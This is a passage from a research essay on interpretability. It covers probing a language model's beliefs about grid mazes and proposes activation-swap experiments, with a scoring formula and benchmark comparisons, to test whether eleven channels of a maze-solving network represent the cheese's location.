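The study also compared the edited predictions with what the simulated pedestrians would do if their beliefs or desires actually changed. The network's top choice was right in 6% to 22% of cases, and the correct destination was among its top five in 33% to 47%, which is better than chance. An edit can therefore change a prediction in the right direction without reproducing the agent's actual response. The study also examined a model of agents, not an agent with goals of its own. In the maze network, nobody labelled any activations as beliefs or desires, and the two may not be separate.

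### Mistakes about the world and mistakes about the goal

A different approach is to decode an agent's beliefs and check whether its actions make sense given those beliefs. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried this with GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI language model, in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*. The model received a grid as text and had to move to a goal square one step at a time.

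The researchers trained probes to reconstruct the grid from the model's activations, recorded before the model began to reason in text. A non-linear probe identified about 70% of squares correctly. On a grid size where it reached 76%, a linear probe reached only 39%. The reconstructed maps were blurry, but even on the largest grids they placed the goal, on average, less than two steps from its true position.

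The researchers then worked out the best moves on each reconstructed map. The model's moves were optimal on these maps 82.5% of the time. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid were optimal on the reconstructed map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many of the model's failures come from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

The 57.9% is hard to interpret without a chance level. On an open grid, two of the four moves often bring the agent closer to the goal, so a random move would be optimal on any map up to half the time. In the densest mazes, where usually only one move is optimal, the figure fell to 37.4%. For most grid sizes, the model's moves fitted the real grid better than the reconstructed one, which suggests the probes missed some of the model's information about the grid. The researchers partly corrected for this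 by allowing several possible positions for the agent and the goal.

The researchers found something closer to a second goal by observing behaviour alone. They put a key in some grids that had no door to unlock. The model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key. When two equally short routes led to the goal and one contained a key, the model collected the key 67% of the time. The researchers suggest that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, the key is like the top-right corner in the maze, because in both cases something learned in training competes with the current target.

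The model's activations also changed as it reasoned. The accuracy of the reconstructed maps fell from 75% to 60%, while the accuracy of a probe for the next move rose from 41.5% to 66.5%. The maze network shows a similar shift from location to direction between its middle and last convolutional layers.

However, Arghal and colleagues could not show that the model uses the information where they decoded it. They replaced the model's activations with those from grids in which the agent or the goal was elsewhere. Replacing them in a single layer, at the text positions where the probes had worked, did not change the model's moves. The moves changed only when they replaced activations in every layer at once, either at the text describing the grid or just before the model gave its move.

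## Experiments that would decide the question

Mini and colleagues showed that swapping the eleven channels changes the mouse's moves, but they didn't compare this change with the effect of moving the cheese itself. That comparison would show how much of the information the network uses about the cheese is in those channels. The design below is a proposal for the maze network, based on methods researchers have used on other networks.

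### Pairs of mazes that differ only in the cheese

A minimal pair is two inputs that differ in a single respect. Here the walls and the mouse's position are the same in both mazes, and only the cheese moves. An experimenter would:

1. Generate a maze and put the mouse at a junction of three corridors, one of which leads to the top-right corner.
2. Place the cheese down one of the other two corridors and run the network. This is the original.
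3. Move the cheese to the remaining corridor and run the network again. This is the donor.
4. Keep the pair only if the mouse's most likely move leads to the cheese both times.
5. Copy the candidate's activations from the donor into the original, let the later layers run, and record the move probabilities.

In the earlier resampling experiments, the donor mazes also had different walls, so the swap could change behaviour for reasons unrelated to the cheese. With a minimal pair, every difference between the two sets of activations comes from the cheese. The junction would also let the experimenter tell whether the mouse was heading for the cheese's new position or had lost track of the cheese, in which case it would probably take the corridor to the corner.

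Because of step 4, the results cover only mazes in which the mouse goes for the cheese. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, applies a similar filter by dropping every example that the model gets wrong.

If we swap every channel in the layer, the later layers receive the same activations as in the donor run, so the mouse's move probabilities must be exactly those of the donor run. Swapping no channels leaves the original probabilities unchanged. We therefore know the effect of a perfect candidate and of a useless one without assuming anything about the network.

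This works only if every route through the network passes through the layer. The eleven channels are in the output of a residual group, which meets that condition. A layer inside a group doesn't, because the residual connection carries information around it.

### A score with fixed ends

Let $\pi_{\text{orig}}$ and $\pi_{\text{donor}}$ be the move probabilities in the two unaltered runs, and $\pi_S$ the probabilities after swapping the candidate $S$. With $d$ as the total variation distance used earlier, the score is

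$$R(S) = 1 - \frac{d(\pi_S,\ \pi_{\text{donor}})}{d(\pi_{\text{orig}},\ \pi_{\text{donor}})}$$

The score is 1 if the swap reproduces the donor's behaviour, 0 if it changes nothing, and negative if it moves the mouse's behaviour further from the donor's. For many pairs, it is safer to sum the numerators and denominators separately and divide the totals, because a few pairs with very small denominators could dominate an average of the individual scores.

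The following numbers are invented. The cheese is on the left in the original and on the right in the donor, and the corner is up.

| Run | Left | Right | Up | Distance to donor | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Donor | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0 | 1 |
| Swap the eleven | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Swap the other 117 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.20 |

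For the eleven channels, $R = 1 - 0.30/0.75 = 0.60$. In this imaginary case they carry most of the signal, and the other channels carry some too.

The last row shows why we should measure the distance to the donor as well as the size of the change. Swapping the 117 channels moves the probabilities by 0.30, which is 40% of the difference between the two unaltered runs. But half of the probability that leaves "left" goes to "up", where there is no cheese, and that shift does not raise $R$.

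Researchers have used similar scales on language models. Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, score a swap 0 if the output doesn't change and 1 if it ends up as far from the original answer as the donor's output is. Mueller and colleagues keep part of a model intact, ablate the rest, and divide the remaining preference for the correct answer by the full model's preference, after subtracting from both the preference that remains when they ablate everything. For one method and model, this ratio averaged 3.2 across parts of different sizes, so on average the parts favoured the correct answer far more strongly than the whole model did. They therefore added a second measure that penalises any distance from 1. $R$ already penalises overshooting, because moving past the donor's probabilities also increases the distance.

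### Swapping everything else

A high score for the eleven channels doesn't show that the rest of the layer is irrelevant. Gupta and colleagues trained small networks to perform a task using parts chosen in advance. The chosen parts passed every swap test on held-out data, but in many of the networks, swapping other parts also changed the output. The researchers had to add a separate penalty during training to prevent this.

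The remedy for the maze network is to calculate $R$ for the other 117 channels as well. There are four clear outcomes:

| $R$ for the eleven | $R$ for the other 117 | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | The eleven are complete |
| High | High | The groups are redundant, and either can redirect the mouse |
| Low | Low | The groups are jointly needed |
| Low | High | The eleven are the wrong set |

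The second and third outcomes depend on which maze is the original. Copying the 117 channels from the donor into the original combines the donor's 117 with the original's eleven. Copying the eleven from the original into the donor produces the same combination, so testing the 117 in one direction also tests the eleven in the other. If both groups can move the mouse's choice from left to right, neither can move it from right to left. Averaging over both directions would therefore hide the redundancy.

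A second kind of minimal pair avoids this problem. The mouse stands at the decision square in both mazes, but only one maze contains cheese. If adding the cheese's signal to either group alone draws the mouse off the path to the corner, the groups are redundant, like the copies in the earlier toy network where one was enough. If the mouse turns only when both groups carry the signal, both are needed.

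A set that is complete scores high, and its complement low, in both directions and with both kinds of pair.

### Donors with different walls

Minimal pairs can't test whether the eleven channels carry information only about the goal, because the walls are the same in both members of a pair. If the channels also carry information about walls, the swap replaces that information with identical information.

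For this we need a donor with the cheese in the new position $c'$ and different walls $m'$. The target is the mouse's behaviour in the original maze $m$ with the cheese moved to $c'$. Since a program generates the mazes, we can simply run the network on that maze and record the answer. The question is whether

$$f(z(c', m'),\, w(c, m)) \approx f(z(c', m),\, w(c', m))$$

We can use the same score with this target in place of the donor's behaviour. Swapping the whole layer no longer gives a high score, because the mouse would move as if it were in the donor's maze and might walk into a wall. Only a candidate that is both complete and specific should score close to 1.

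Mueller and colleagues use donors of this kind. In one task, a language model answers multiple-choice questions. To find the activations that record the position of the right answer rather than its letter, they use donors in which both differ. In Llama-3.1, swapping all the activations at one point in the text gave the predicted answer in 46% of cases on average, compared with 77% for swapping only a learned subspace.

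### Rival candidates

A score of 0.6 would be hard to interpret without other candidates' scores for comparison. The experimenter should choose all the candidates before generating the final mazes. Mueller and colleagues take a similar precaution by keeping one of their test sets private.

| Candidate | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|
| The eleven channels | How much visual selection found |
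| The seven "effective" channels | Whether channels 7, 42, 44 and 99 add anything |
| The eleven with the highest automatic tracking scores | Whether a formula selects better than people do |
| Random sets of eleven with equally large effects on behaviour | Whether the chosen channels matter because of the cheese |
| A learned subspace with eleven dimensions | Whether whole channels are the right units |

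The learned subspace consists of eleven perpendicular directions in the 128-dimensional space of channels, and the experimenter would use the same eleven at every position in the grid. If the columns of a matrix $V$ contain these directions, the swap at each position is

$$h_{\text{new}} = h + VV^{\top}(h' - h)$$

This extends the earlier formula from one direction to eleven. A search would adjust $V$ on training mazes to maximise $R$. That would give the search a large advantage over people, who never saw the scores.

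The benchmark results suggest how large that advantage might be. On the multiple-choice task above, an algorithm that selected among the model's own activations, without combining them into new directions, averaged 66%. The learned subspace reached 77%, and latents from sparse autoencoders 58%. Across their tasks, Mueller and colleagues found that learned subspaces usually did best, while sparse autoencoders did no better than the model's ordinary units. So a modest lead for the learned subspace in the maze network wouldn't be surprising or show that channels are a bad choice of unit.

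An automatic selection may also depend on which mazes the experimenter uses. Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, a report on a public competition based on MIB, describe a team that guarded against a similar problem when looking for important connections in language models. The team recalculated each connection's importance on many random resamples of the training examples and dropped connections that were helpful in some resamples and harmful in others. In the maze network, the experimenter could recalculate the tracking scores on random resamples of the mazes and count how often each channel stays in the top eleven.

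### What would refute the visual selection

Almost any result could look like a partial success afterwards, so the experimenter should set the thresholds in advance. The exact values are a matter of judgement, but these seem reasonable:

- The eleven channels capture the network's representation of the cheese's location if they score at least 0.9 on both tests, with and without different walls, and the other 117 score at most 0.1 on minimal pairs.
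- They are the wrong set if the other 117 score higher than they do in both directions.
- Visual selection is a poor method if the automatically chosen eleven beat the visual eleven by more than 0.2, or if the visual eleven don't clearly beat the random sets.
- Whole channels are the wrong unit if the learned subspace scores above 0.9 and no set of eleven channels scores above 0.6.

A statistical test can define "clearly". *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* compares a proposed part of a network with 100 random parts to test whether it beats at least 90% of all such parts. To pass at the usual 5% significance level, the eleven channels would have to beat at least 96 of 100 random sets.

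The result also depends on where the random sets are drawn from. The same paper examines a circuit, a small part of a network that supposedly performs a task, in this case completing the documentation of computer code. Removing this circuit did significantly more damage than removing random parts of the rest of the network. It did not do more damage than removing random parts of the whole network, which could include pieces of the circuit. For the maze network, drawing the random sets from the other 117 channels avoids this overlap.

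The resampling and retargeting results suggest an outcome between these thresholds. For example, scores of 0.5 for the eleven channels and 0.3 for the rest would mean that Grietzer and Turner found one substantial part of the representation but missed another.

### Ranges, layers and retrained networks

The network computes every activation used in these swaps on some maze, whereas Mini and colleagues wrote in values by hand. The channels can still conflict, as in the resampling experiments, with one group signalling cheese on the left and another signalling cheese on the right. The experimenter could compare this with an image that contains two pieces of cheese. If the mouse behaves the same way in both cases, the swap probably works by giving the later layers two competing signals rather than through some stranger effect of the mixture.

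The learned subspace needs a stricter check, because swapping it can push individual channels to values they never otherwise take. The experimenter should record each channel's range over several thousand ordinary mazes and report how often the swap pushes a channel outside its range. If the subspace scores well only when this happens, it may be using a dormant pathway.

The eleven channels all come from one layer, and the representation might be easier to isolate in another. $R$ can be compared across layers because swapping all the activations scores exactly 1 at the output of every residual group. Language-model results can vary greatly between layers. In Qwen-2.5, swapping all the activations at one point in the text moved the answer's position correctly in 49% of cases averaged over layers, but in 99% at the best layer. An experimenter who searches all the layers should choose the best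 one on different mazes from those used for the final score, or the search will inflate that score.

Training assigns roles to channels arbitrarily, so an experiment on a retrained network should repeat the selection procedure rather than reuse channels 7, 8 and 42. People inspect the new network and pick channels that seem to follow the cheese, and the experimenter calculates $R$ for their choice. Taufeeque and colleagues took a similar approach when they applied automatic labels to four retrained Sokoban networks.

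Langosco and colleagues' other fourteen maze networks are a convenient place to start. Mini and colleagues briefly examined the behaviour of thirteen of the fifteen, each trained with a different cheese region. In all thirteen, the mouse was less likely to go to cheese that was far from the top-right corner or a long walk from the decision square. The straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese predicted this less consistently, with no effect in three networks and a small effect in the opposite direction in one.

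The two remaining networks, trained with cheese only in the top-right 1 by 1 and 2 by 2 squares, would make good controls because they didn't pursue cheese outside the top-right area. If inspectors found channels in these networks that followed the cheese just as clearly, visible tracking would be poor evidence that a network pursues what it tracks. But the networks differ in their training regions as well as their random starting points, so the experimenter should also retrain the 5 by 5 network several times.

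### Practising on networks with a known mechanism

We don't know the maze network's true representation, so we can't directly measure how often visual selection, or any other method, finds it. Researchers have addressed this problem by building networks whose mechanism they already know.

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. The compiler breaks the program into steps, translates each step into a component, and assembles the components into layers. Each variable in the program gets its own subspace. For example, one program calculates the share of letters so far that are "x". The compiled network holds its running information in 14 dimensions. Twelve describe the input, one records whether the current letter is an "x", and one holds the share.

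These networks are unrealistically tidy. Most of their weights and activations are zero, so a person could easily find the variable by eye. Lindner and colleagues also made them less tidy by training a projection that compresses the variables into fewer dimensions. Some variables then have to share dimensions, which should make them harder to find by eye, though a learned subspace might still recover them.

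To get more realistic networks, Gupta and colleagues trained a new transformer to implement each of 85 compiled circuits, plus a simplified version of one found in GPT-2. The training rewards the network if swapping a chosen part has the effect that the program predicts, and penalises it if swapping any other part changes the output. The resulting weights look much more like those of an ordinary trained network.

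They used 16 of these networks to compare five methods for finding circuits. Earlier comparisons mostly treated circuits found by hand as the correct answer, and hadn't shown a clear difference between two of the methods, ACDC and subnetwork probing. In these networks the true circuits are known, and ACDC was clearly better (p ≈ 0.0004). The networks are small and each performs only one task, so the ranking may not hold for larger ones. But the result shows that circuits found by hand can be too unreliable for judging other methods.

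Mueller and colleagues trained another such network for their benchmark and tested how well different methods ranked its true connections above the others. A perfect ranking scores 1, and a random ranking scored 0.44. The best method scored 0.81, but the most direct method, which swaps each connection in turn and measures the effect, scored 0.28, worse than random. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran the direct method on too few examples, and that the effects of single connections may not predict the effect of several together. The second explanation is a further reason to swap the eleven channels as a group.

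We could run a similar test for the maze by training convolutional networks to solve it with the cheese's location planted in eleven channels that we choose. In some networks, each of the eleven would show the location by itself, while in others only weighted sums of channels would. People who didn't know which channels we had chosen would then pick the ones that seemed to follow the cheese. If they found ten of the eleven in the first kind of network and two in the second, we would know that their method works only when individual channels show the cheese's location. This would tell us how much to conclude from a set of channels picked by eye, though not which kind of network the original is.

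Benchmarks also show that a failed search can be ambiguous. Mueller and colleagues looked for the activations that language models use to carry the one when adding two-digit numbers. In Gemma-2, every method performed at chance level, and in Llama-3.1 the best averaged 54%. The models may not carry the one at all, or they may do so in a form that the methods can't isolate. Arad and colleagues report that in the later competition, one team's new method raised the average score for finding a city's country in Llama-3.1 from 58% to 70%, but reached only 53% for carrying the one. The team's more flexible, non-linear version did about equally well on most tasks. Arad and colleagues call for more controls on such flexible methods, citing the proof by Sutter and colleagues described earlier.

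### Statistical tests of circuits

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* turns three properties of an ideal circuit into formal tests:

- Equivalence: on a random example, the circuit and the full model should be equally likely to do better than the other.
- Independence: with the circuit removed, the remaining network's performance should be statistically unrelated to the full model's.
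- Minimality: removing any connection from the circuit should do more damage than removing a connection from a random path that the researchers added themselves and assume to be useless.

The paper applies the tests to six published circuits. Two came from Tracr and passed all three tests, as they should. The circuits that researchers had discovered in trained networks did worse:

| Circuit's task | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
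|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing a repeated sequence | fail | pass | pass |
| Completing code documentation | fail | fail | pass |
| Identifying who receives an object | fail | fail | fail |
| Choosing a later year | fail | fail | fail |

The first two circuits come from very small networks and the last two from GPT-2. Removing about half of the connections in the circuit for choosing a later year did not make it less faithful to the model. All four circuits were far better than random parts of the same size, so the failures show only that the circuits are imperfect.

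A circuit passes the first two tests if the data don't show a difference, so a test with too few examples lets a bad circuit through, and the paper doesn't measure how often this happens. The equivalence test also counts only whether the circuit or the model did better, so a circuit could pass even if its output differs greatly from the model's on every example. $R$ avoids this by comparing the outputs pair by pair.

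The minimality test would help show whether each of the maze network's eleven channels belongs in the set. The experimenter would add a random channel from the other 117 to the eleven, remove it again, and record how much $R$ changes, repeating this many times to measure how much a presumably useless channel matters. If removing channel 42 from the eleven changes $R$ no more than removing a random channel does, channel 42 probably doesn't belong. Since each of the eleven channels gets its own test, each test should use a significance level of about 0.45% instead of 5%. The experimenter should also remove channels in pairs, in case two duplicate each other.

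### What no swap can settle

If the eleven channels passed all of these tests, we would know that the network relies on them, and on nothing else in the layer, to locate the cheese in mazes like the ones tested. To find out whether the channels represent a goal, we would still need the earlier comparison between mazes where the mouse pursues the cheese and mazes where it ignores the cheese.

The tests fully address only one of the three meanings of "intrinsic", which is whether the network itself uses the information. They can cover only the units and variables that somebody thought to test. An experimenter who moves the cheese and keeps the walls fixed has already decided to look for "where the cheese is". Mueller and colleagues note that the concepts a language model uses may not relate to those a person would use for the same task. The maze network might instead encode something like "the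 yellow patch nearest the usual route", which changes when the cheese moves and would produce the same scores on most pairs. An experimenter who thought of this alternative could test it with new pairs.

No swap can settle the remaining meaning, whether the channels represent the cheese independently of any observer. On Shea's account, the answer depends partly on the network's training history, which $R$ doesn't measure. Egan would attribute the content "cheese" to the theorist's explanation whatever the scores were.
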